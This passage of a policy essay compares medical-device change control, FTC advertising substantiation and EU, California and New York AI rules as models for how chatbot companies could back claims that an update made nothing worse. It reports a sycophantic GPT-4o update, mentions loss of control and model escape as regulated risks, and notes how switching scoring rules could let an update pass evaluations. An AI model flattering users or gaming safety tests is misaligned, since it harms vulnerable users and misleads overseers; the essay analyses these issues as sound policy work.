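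IBM's score of 95 in the transparency index shows that a company can disclose far more than OpenAI or Anthropic does. But IBM submitted an open-weight model and sells mainly to businesses, so it had less to hide from competitors and more to gain from openness than a company selling a closed consumer chatbot.

### Would it cost too much?

A company that updates its chatbot every week can't write a system card each time, but the software that runs the tests could fill in the versions, dates, counts and intervals automatically. The invented disclosure above would take 12,000 replies for each of 13 measures, or 156,000 in total. If 500 million people each received one reply a week, that would be about 0.03% of the week's replies.

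Human work is harder to reduce. Having people grade 500 replies from each version to find the judge's error rate would take about 33 hours at two minutes per reply. Testing many subgroups separately would also take far more prompts. For routine updates, a company could check the judge monthly and state the date of the last check, although an update that changed the model's style would need a new check. An urgent repair, such as OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, shouldn't wait for any of this.

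The company can also avoid these requirements by making a smaller claim. If it announces only that a model is warmer, it doesn't need a non-inferiority test of sycophancy. The ten items apply when it tells users that something did not get worse.

If disclosure is voluntary and a careful claim takes days of work, some companies will say nothing, and users will know less than they did from OpenAI's one sentence. One company declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index, saying its team was too busy to prepare a report.

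## Change control for medical software and drugs

A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States must decide before each change whether the Food and Drug Administration has to review it first, whereas a chatbot company can release updates whenever it likes and describe them in as much detail as it chooses.

Many medical devices, including software, reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. A later change needs a new 510(k) if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for better or worse, or if it greatly changes what the device is for.

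### Deciding whether a software change needs review

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks the decision into four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the company probably needs only to record its reasoning.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification the FDA last cleared? Again, a record is probably enough.
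3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or add or alter a safeguard that prevents such harm? If so, the company probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the company probably needs a new 510(k).

The company answers these questions itself, so many changes never reach an FDA reviewer. It keeps the answers on file, and an FDA investigator can ask to see them.

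In one of the FDA's examples, a surgical robot stops moving when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The manufacturer widens the tolerance to reduce unnecessary stops and concludes from its own analysis that the wider tolerance is safe. The manufacturer still needs a new 510(k) because the change alters a safeguard against serious injury. Loosening a chatbot's safety rules to reduce needless refusals would be a similar change.

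The FDA also tells companies to look for unintended effects, such as an operating system upgrade disturbing the software that controls a device's hardware. The agency gives particular attention to "infrastructure" changes, such as switching compilers, which engineers don't expect to alter what the device does. Anthropic's token-selection bug of August 2025 arose from such a change, when engineers removed an old workaround. A written assessment might not have revealed the hidden compiler fault, but it would have made someone ask what else the workaround was doing.

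If a company concludes from its risk assessment that a change could significantly affect safety, it has to file a new 510(k) even if every test goes well. If it concludes that the change could not, but a test gives an unexpected result, it should reconsider. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model update because its scores were good, even though testers were uneasy about it.

When a company can't estimate how likely a software failure is to cause harm, the FDA advises judging the risk by the severity of the harm alone. A chatbot company often has no failure rate for a harm it has only just thought of. Under this approach, it could not treat the missing rate as a sign that the risk is low.

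### Regression testing under IEC 62304

The FDA's guidance leaves the details of software development to IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical software. The standard sorts software into three classes by how badly a fault could hurt someone, and requires more work for the higher classes.

After a change, the company must run regression tests, add new tests where necessary, and review whether the change affects existing safeguards. It must also track the exact version of each component, including those from other companies.

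IEC 62304 does not set a sample size or a margin. The testing it requires would suit a chatbot's harness and serving software, where a fault such as Claude Code's deleted-reasoning bug is plainly a defect. But the standard gives a company little help in deciding how many replies to test to rule out a rise in sycophancy.

### What goes into a change control plan

A company that retrains its model every few months could spend much of its time preparing 510(k)s. Since December 2022, US law has let companies submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with a device. If the FDA authorizes both, the company can make the planned changes without another submission.

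FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. The August 2025 version keeps these parts and also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) uses the same structure in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90, 2026).

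The description lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the company can test, and every change has to stay within the device's intended use. For example, "retrain on new data from the same kinds of patients to raise sensitivity" could qualify, but "improve the model" would be too vague. The company also says how often it expects to update the software, whether the software will update itself, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

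The protocol describes how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The company has to choose its measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. IMDRF wants those criteria to be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". Developers must not have access to the test data. If the company plans to reuse the test data, the FDA asks how it will keep developers from learning too much about the data. Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated this problem.

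The FDA expects the company to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The company also has to check that the device still meets any specification the change could affect, including those the company didn't mean to alter. In effect, this is a no-regression requirement with written baselines and measures.

If a change fails its criteria, the company must record the failure and cannot release the change. It can test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A company could abuse that exception by finding an excuse for each failure and retesting until the change passes by luck. An inspector could at least see how many attempts the company made, because it has to record its failures.

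The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. Each part of OpenAI's GPT-4o update had looked beneficial alone, but the combined update was sycophantic. An impact assessment would have helped OpenAI only if someone had thought to ask about sycophancy.

Finally, the company has to plan how it will tell users about updates. The FDA recommends that the device's labeling mention the change control plan and, after an update, describe what changed, how well the device now performs and what data the company used. IMDRF suggests that a minor update may need only a release notice, while one that will disrupt people's work may need advance warning. Both advise against listing changes the company hasn't made yet, because users might think they already have them.

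Most of these details are recommendations, and a company can propose another approach. But once the FDA has authorized a plan, a company that departs from it generally breaks the law, and the agency can seize the product or seek a court order. OpenAI and Anthropic face no comparable penalty if they skip a test they promised to run.

### A patient monitor, from proposal to release

The FDA illustrates the process with hypothetical devices. One is a program for intensive care units that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms.

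In its plan, the manufacturer proposes that the false-alarm rate must fall significantly and that sensitivity to real emergencies must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. Spotify combines success metrics and guardrails similarly. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points.

The manufacturer can play the same recorded signals to both versions. If the versions disagree on 5% of emergencies, half in each direction, the manufacturer needs about 340 emergencies for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% significance level. If it tested each version on different patients, it would need about 1,240 emergencies per version.

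In the FDA's example, the manufacturer collects the data, retrains the model and runs the tests in its protocol. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer then updates the labeling, tells users, records the change and releases it without a new 510(k).

The FDA describes the manufacturer's aim as "maintaining or increasing sensitivity", but the test would allow a small loss. A hospital that read only the stated aim could think the new version misses no more emergencies than the old one. The labeling should prevent this misunderstanding because it reports the updated performance.

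The FDA then describes a case in which retraining leaves false alarms and sensitivity unchanged but enables the monitor to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but it needs a new submission to do so. The plan covers only the improvements that the manufacturer described and knew how to test, and it contains no method for testing predictions.

### Which version a later submission must use

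Updates made under a plan could gradually reduce a device's performance. US law partly guards against this. A company whose 510(k) uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorized before any changes were made under the plan.

Suppose the FDA clears the monitor at 90% sensitivity, and updates under the plan lower this to 88%. Anyone who later uses the monitor as a predicate must compare their device with the 90% version. Without this rule, 88% would become the baseline, and the next device could be slightly worse again.

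The starting point can still move, because once the FDA clears a later 510(k) for a device that includes the planned changes, that device can itself serve as a predicate. The agency asks for a summary of those changes and needs to understand how the device performs now, but it does not intend to review again whether each change was adequate. So the rule keeps a decline from automatically lowering the standard, but it can't guarantee that the standard never falls.

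It also does little to protect improvements. A monitor that has become much better than the original can lose most of its gains and still pass, as happened in the simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon.

The FDA's 2017 guidance has a similar safeguard for companies without a plan. They have to compare each changed device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, not with the previous release, so many small changes can add up to one that needs review.

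### Precedents from drug factories and hospital laboratories

Drug companies face a similar problem when they change how they make a biological drug, such as an antibody produced by living cells. A larger tank or a different nutrient can subtly alter the molecule even though the company means to make the same drug.

Under ICH Q5E, an international guideline from 2004, the company compares the drug before and after the change. The two versions have to be highly similar but not necessarily identical, and the company has to know enough about the drug to conclude that any differences won't make it less safe or effective. The company starts with laboratory analysis and moves on to animal or human studies if the analysis leaves doubt.

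ICH Q5E also warns that the routine tests for releasing a batch are generally not enough to judge a manufacturing change, because companies choose them to confirm ordinary quality rather than to describe the drug fully. Similarly, the effect of Claude Code's word limits showed up only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. A company that moves a model to new chips or compresses it to save money is also trying to deliver the same product by a different process, and like the drug company, it has to show that it succeeded.

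Hospital laboratories frequently run much smaller checks. The chemicals they use to test blood arrive in batches called lots, and a new lot can shift every patient's result. EP26, a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, describes how a laboratory can check a new lot before using it. The laboratory decides how large a shift would matter to patients, works out how many samples it needs, and tests the same samples with the old and new lots.

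Comparing two lots of a medical test can take very few patient samples. Suppose a glucose test has a standard deviation of 3 mg/dL on repeated measurements, and a shift of 6 mg/dL would matter. If the lots are equally good, five patient samples give at least an 80% chance of ruling out a shift that large in either direction. Halving the tolerable shift raises the number of samples to 18. A chatbot company needs thousands of replies because it usually counts uncommon yes-or-no events, each of which provides much less information than a precise measurement.

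Laboratories use real patient samples for this check because manufactured control samples can react differently to a new lot. A control sample's result might shift when patients' results don't, or stay the same when they do. Artificial test prompts have the same weakness, and replaying real conversations is the nearest equivalent to using patient samples. Laboratories also face gradual decline over a series of lots.

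### How the controls work in practice

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a PCCP to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated program had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and to be non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

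Fixed targets help prevent gradual decline because they stay the same across updates. They help less if the original version comfortably exceeded them, since a later version could be worse and still pass. A single published update also can't show how often these plans stop bad updates, and companies have little reason to publicize failures.

The FDA recommends that public summaries of authorized devices describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. Companies can leave out trade secrets, and it is unclear how much they disclose in practice.

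In February 2026, the UK's medical regulator, the MHRA, examined the difficulties of applying such plans to AI, as part of a program called AI Airlock. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the views of invited experts who discussed three real products. The experts did not put an update through a plan, and their conclusions are not MHRA policy. The UK had not yet written PCCPs into its device regulations.

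The most relevant product was NHS Safe Summarisation, which uses a large language model to summarize patients' records for clinicians. The delegates thought a plan could cover small edits to its prompts, but would usually not cover a switch to another version of the underlying model. A model update that an AI company treats as routine could therefore send a medical product built on that model back to regulators.

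The delegates may have been too relaxed about prompts. They said that edits should be well documented and keep performance within set limits, but Anthropic's experience with one line about word counts suggests that even a small edit needs broad testing, because it can have a large effect.

They also doubted that ordinary regression testing would work for the summaries, and suggested measuring invented facts, missing clinical information and misplaced emphasis instead. A second AI model could do some of the scoring, but it might miss the same things as the first.

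Clinicians check the summaries, and the delegates worried that clinicians would check less carefully as they came to trust the tool. The combined system of clinician and software could then become less safe without any update, and a comparison of two software versions would not detect it. A hospital might notice the less careful checking if clinicians spent less time on each review or gave less feedback.

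The other products raised problems with test data. DeepX AI's tool helps assess possible skin cancers, but UK datasets contain few images of darker skin, so a good average could hide poor results for some patients. The delegates supported letting a plan include retraining to close such gaps. Eye2Gene helps identify inherited eye diseases from retinal scans and genetic data. As it covers more genes, a fixed test set will become less representative, but replacing the set changes the standard the company uses to judge each update.

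The delegates agreed strongly that regulators need to consider the cumulative effect of small updates, but they did not settle how much change should trigger a new review. They also wanted plans to specify when a company would return to an earlier version. Some thought going back to a system without AI might be unrealistic once a hospital had reorganized its staff and routines around the tool.

### Where the comparison fails

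The patient monitor is intended for one task in one kind of hospital unit. A PCCP relies heavily on that limit, because it lets the FDA specify which changes need a new submission. A general chatbot helps with tax forms, poetry, code and grief. Almost nothing falls outside its intended use, so requiring changes to stay within that use would exclude very few of them. Delegates at the MHRA workshop had trouble with a much milder case, a device intended for "all patients".

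The monitor also has a measurable endpoint, because doctors can look back and decide whether a patient became unstable, even if they sometimes disagree. Flattery has no such endpoint, so companies often rely on judge models to assess it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on PCCPs sets no validation thresholds for such judges.

Generative AI is difficult to regulate under existing medical rules. These systems can accept open-ended requests, perform many tasks and answer similar questions differently, according to HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a discussion paper on the problem on 18 August 2026. It contains 26 questions and is not even draft guidance, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026).

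Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes an idea in the FDA's paper, which is to use the assessment before a device goes on sale as a baseline and test modified versions on the same capabilities. AI companies already compare models in a similar way, but here a regulator would have seen the baseline. The FDA also asks what should happen when an outside supplier updates the model inside a device.

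Speed is another obstacle. IMDRF acknowledges that plans take more time to prepare and review, and that revising an authorized plan will probably require a new authorization. This is tolerable for a monitor that changes once or twice a year, but it would work poorly for a chatbot that changes every week, often in ways its developers didn't foresee when they wrote the plan. It could also delay urgent repairs.

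The stakes usually differ as well. A missed alarm in intensive care can kill a patient, while most changes in a chatbot's tone would at worst annoy users. Requiring a regulator's permission for every such change would deprive users of many improvements. The case for advance review is stronger when a company promotes a chatbot for a dangerous use, or has evidence that many people already rely on it for such a use.

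### What a chatbot company could borrow

A company can write its plan before it runs the test, even if no regulator requires it. Before making GPT-5 warmer, OpenAI could have described the intended change as a friendlier tone in everyday conversation, with no change to facts or advice. To pass, the update would have had to produce a tone users preferred and raise sycophancy by less than 1 point compared with both the launch version and the latest one. OpenAI could also have set a separate limit for distressed users and promised not to claim "no rise in sycophancy" if the update failed.

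Because the chatbot has unlimited uses, the company could limit its no-regression claim to some of them, such as coding, health questions and emotional support, and define a few measures for each. People with other uses would at least know that the claim didn't cover them. The measures would miss some harms, as every test suite does, so the company would also need to watch for complaints and add measures when it found a gap.

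The FDA's questions about unintended effects transfer most easily to model updates because they don't depend on a medical endpoint. An engineer who changes a compiler, a memory feature or a line of a system prompt can write down what else the change might affect and who will check. For a small change, this might take a few minutes, and the notes would give investigators somewhere to start if users complained.

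Notifying users of changes would also make sense for model updates, especially when those users are companies that build on someone else's model. A hospital supplier needs advance warning, an exact name for each version, and enough time with both the old and new versions to repeat its checks.

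## What advertising law and AI rules require behind such a claim

A US chatbot company doesn't need a regulator's approval to announce that an update made nothing worse, but it must already have evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, treats every objective claim about a product as an assurance that the company has a reasonable basis for it. In its 1984 policy statement on the subject, the FTC explained that people would rely less on a claim if they knew the company had no reasonable basis for it. A company that makes a claim without that basis breaks the law even if the claim later proves true.

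The advertising substantiation doctrine covers what a company says directly and what people could reasonably take it to mean. OpenAI can call a chatbot delightful without testing it, because that is an opinion, but "no rise in sycophancy" is an objective claim and needs evidence. A company's post promoting its own product is probably advertising, even though the policy statement predates social media. It is less clear whether a technical report written for researchers counts as advertising.

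### Claims that cite tests

When an ad says "tests prove" something, the company must have at least the level of evidence it advertises. OpenAI made this kind of claim in its post of 15 August 2025, in a sentence beginning "Internal tests show". To support it, OpenAI needed results comparing the warmer version of GPT-5 with the previous personality, not just the launch version's score.

Those results had to be strong enough to support what people took the sentence to mean, and the FTC accepts consumer surveys as evidence of that meaning. Suppose a survey found that most readers took it to mean that any rise in flattery was too small to notice. A test with 500 replies from each version might then be insufficient even if it found no rise, because it couldn't rule out a rise of 2.3 points. The FTC challenges only reasonable interpretations, so the company wouldn't have to prove that no user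 would see more flattery.

*Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide from the law firm Kelley Drye, advises that test results should be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. That works for a claim that a toothpaste removes more plaque than its rival. For a no-regression claim, a company could misread the advice and cite the lack of a significant difference as evidence, which would favor small tests because they are less likely to detect a real regression. The equivalent standard would be passing a non-inferiority test with a stated margin.

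### Claims that don't mention tests

If OpenAI had written only that the new version was no more sycophantic than the old one, it would still have needed a reasonable basis for that claim. The FTC weighs six factors to decide how much evidence is enough. The right-hand column of the table is an attempt to apply these factors to sycophancy, not an FTC ruling.

| Factor | Application to "no rise in sycophancy" |
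|---|---|
| Type of claim | Specific, and hard for users to check, which favors more evidence |
| Product | A general chatbot that some people use for emotional support |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Mostly unwanted praise, but possibly serious harm to people in distress |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Users and developers can adopt the update with less checking of their own |
| Cost of the evidence | Low for a 1-point margin (about 2,500 shared prompts in the earlier example), very high for rare harms |
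| What experts consider reasonable | No agreed standard, though Miller recommends error bars and Kübler and colleagues recommend paired tests |

Kelley Drye calls expert opinion the most important factor in deciding how much evidence a claim needs, and notes that health and safety claims generally need stronger support. For a claim about everyday flattery, a paired test on a few thousand prompts would be a sensible minimum, since it costs little and follows the researchers' advice. A company that told clinics its update was safe for distressed patients would need a separate test on conversations with such patients.

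A company must also have its evidence before it makes the claim. The FTC sometimes considers later tests when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the original evidence was adequate, or how broad an order to impose, but those tests can't replace ones the company should have run beforehand. In October 2025 OpenAI published emotional reliance test results for the August version of GPT-5. Even if those tests had covered sycophancy, OpenAI could not have relied on them in August unless it had already run them.

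### Has the FTC acted on such a claim?

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on OpenAI and sycophancy mentions no FTC case. Its four authors had all been senior technologists at US agencies, one of them the FTC's chief technologist. It came out on 30 July, two weeks before OpenAI made its claim about the warmer GPT-5, so it deals with the April update to GPT-4o.

The brief reported that OpenAI had described its fixes only in general terms and had not separately arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It then listed questions the company had not answered:

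- Which measures does OpenAI use, and how did the April update score on them compared with earlier models?
- What score did an update need for release?
- How did OpenAI test whether its fixes had worked?

An FTC investigator examining a no-regression claim would need much the same information. Unlike university researchers, who can only ask for a company's evidence, the FTC can demand it.

The public might not hear about such a demand, because the FTC asks individual companies for their evidence through nonpublic requests and rarely reveals an investigation before it ends. Users can therefore infer little from the lack of a public case about whether a company had good evidence. The doctrine also doesn't require a company to publish its evidence, so OpenAI could have had an excellent test on file in August 2025 and lawfully posted only one sentence.

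### The EU's test for a model that is no riskier

European rules for the most powerful AI models include a formal version of "no worse than before". It appears in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which the European Commission released in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to sign because regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. Meta had not signed by August 2025.

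The chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Companies must always assess four of them: large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

For each risk, a company can compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

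The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all of the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Lower is better here because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. The company may disregard a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
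3. The company knows of no difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

In judging the benchmarks and the known differences, the company must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error.

### How small is a negligible margin?

The second condition resembles a non-inferiority test, but Samwald and colleagues did not set a number for "negligible". Some tolerance is necessary. If a company compared a new model with an identical old one on six benchmarks, and chance alone decided which scored higher on each, the new model would score higher on at least one benchmark in about 63 of 64 attempts, ignoring ties.

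Without a number, though, a company could treat a weak test as a pass. Suppose both models get the same score on the same 200 questions, but 20 answers change from right to wrong or the reverse. The upper bound on the increase in the error rate is then about 3.7 percentage points. The company would need about 1,550 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point increase. The required safety margin favors a strict reading, in which the upper bound, not just the observed difference, has to be negligible. A company could adopt that reading today by stating its largest acceptable increase before running the benchmarks.

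The Code also sets a quality standard for these benchmarks. Companies have to run them with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- **Internal validity:** the results are as accurate as possible for the test itself. A company might show this with large enough samples, measures of significance and power, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions were not in the training data.
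- **External validity:** the results are a good guide to behavior outside the test. A company might document how the test differs from real use.
- **Reproducibility:** others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

This is a good description of what a no-regression test needs, and it explicitly mentions statistical power. But the techniques it lists are examples, so a company can choose others, and it doesn't specify a sample size.

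Scoring rules can also decide whether a model passes. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. Under that rule, an update that refuses more often looks more capable and therefore more dangerous, whereas counting refusals as failures would make it look safer. OpenAI chose the cautious rule and disclosed it. But a company could make an update pass without changing the risk if it switched rules between testing the reference model and testing the new one.

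### What passing lets a company skip

A company that finds its new model similarly safe or safer gains four exemptions:

- It doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release.
- It doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access for that risk after release, including to the model's reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report, the document that explains why the model's risks are acceptable.
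- If the model passes for every risk the company has identified, it doesn't have to send the AI Office a fresh report every six months.

A finding of "no worse" therefore reduces the evidence available to outsiders, including the people best placed to discover that the finding was wrong. The company must still send the AI Office its Model Report, with a justification for each part of the comparison and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

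The case for the exemptions is that they save effort. Campos, who founded the risk-management organization SaferAI, gave the example of a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and protects the others in a similar way, most of the work should go into the largest. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a company that made a minor change every week could not wait for a new evaluation each time. Without the exemptions, outside evaluators would spend their time confirming that small models are weaker than large ones instead of examining the models most likely to be dangerous.

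CSET objected that the limits on publication significantly reduce public scrutiny. Even without the exemption, a company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) praised outside evaluation because companies no longer judge their own work. Under the exemption, a company still does, and its judgment determines whether anyone else will check.

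The test also partly rewards a company for looking less carefully, because the third condition concerns only differences the company knows about. The Code counters this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. But a company could search in good faith and still miss a large change. In Kaplan's experiments, a model that looked unchanged with reasoning switched on was 30 points worse with it off.

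Bio-creep is another danger. The text does not explicitly bar a model that passed by comparison from becoming the next reference model, provided it also completed the full assessment. The AI Office could close most of this gap by requiring every comparison to also include the original, fully evaluated model.

Of the two main exemptions, the one from publication is much harder to defend than the one from outside evaluation. Outside evaluators are scarce, so skipping them is reasonable for a truly minor update. But the company has already written its justification for the AI Office, and the Code lets it remove sensitive details before publishing. A page naming the reference model, the benchmarks, both sets of scores and the margin would take very little work.

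### When a company changes a model already on the market

Under the Code, a company has to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for acceptable risk has materially weakened. Examples include more post-training, access to new tools, or more computing power per answer, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. A company that makes such a change on purpose must normally finish a full new assessment before release. The report must also include the system prompt, so the AI Office can see instructions that users usually can't.

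Most of the updates described earlier would probably not meet this standard. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time, it reduced the computing power behind each answer, which is unlikely to make a model more dangerous. A large increase in thinking time would be more likely to require a new assessment. The company is the first to judge which changes are material.

The AI Office can now question those judgments. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions. The Office can also run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or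 €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office may struggle to compare the answers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points at which companies make value judgments and have each company explain its choices. The threshold below which a difference counts as negligible would be a good candidate for that list.

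### Modified high-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for systems with high-risk uses. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery. A general chatbot that helps someone plan dinner isn't in this group, but a company might build a high-risk product on the same model.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications.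 Predetermined change control plans for medical devices work in much the same way.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants using another company's model, which it reaches through an alias. The supplier points the alias to a new version and announces that quality has not declined. If the software now ranks some groups of applicants lower, the seller may have to repeat its assessment. The supplier's announcement will not help the seller decide whether it must, so the seller needs to run its own test on job applications.

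### California and New York

Two US states regulate changes to the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the New York law as closely following California's in many respects. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

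California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the summary in ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. In New York, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The developers can put all this in a system card.

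The New York list does not include the old version's scores or a comparison with them, so a developer could publish a complete report on a modified model without revealing whether it was better or worse than the one it replaced.

The developer also has a large say in which updates need a report. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in January, requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need one. A company could set that threshold high, but it would have to do so publicly and in advance, and New York could penalize a large developer that didn't follow its own framework.

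The same bill bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Of the provisions in the two AI laws, this is the closest to the FTC's doctrine. A developer that claimed without good grounds that an update had not made its model more useful for building weapons could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban would not cover a baseless claim about sycophancy.

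### Behaviors these rules leave out

New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A model's flattery could harm thousands of people in separate conversations without meeting that definition.

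The EU Code is a little broader because it also requires companies to look for systemic risks other than harmful manipulation, and it gives risks to public mental health as an example. An update that reinforced delusions in many users might count as such a risk, if the company or the AI Office concluded that the harm was large enough and specific to highly capable models. Ordinary sycophancy doesn't fit the Code's definition of harmful manipulation well, because that definition concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

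| Change after an update | US advertising law | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colder or warmer tone | Only if the company makes an objective claim about it | No | No |
| More flattery | Only if the company makes a claim | Probably only if the harm is widespread and severe | No |
| More mistakes in code | Only if the company makes a claim | No | No |
| More help with biological weapons | Only if the company makes a claim | Yes | Yes, if the modification is substantial |

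Users can consider an update a regression even if it meets these rules. Word limits in Claude Code lowered a score on one of Anthropic's evaluations by 3%, which customers would call a regression. But a model that has become worse at programming may more easily qualify as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's comparison test, because it may also have become worse at cyberattacks. Developers therefore could not conclude from that label that a new version writes code as well as the previous one.

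The main legal check on tone, everyday sycophancy and coding quality is the FTC's, and it applies only when a company makes a claim. If OpenAI had made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 without mentioning sycophancy, none of these rules would have required it to measure whether the model had become more flattering.
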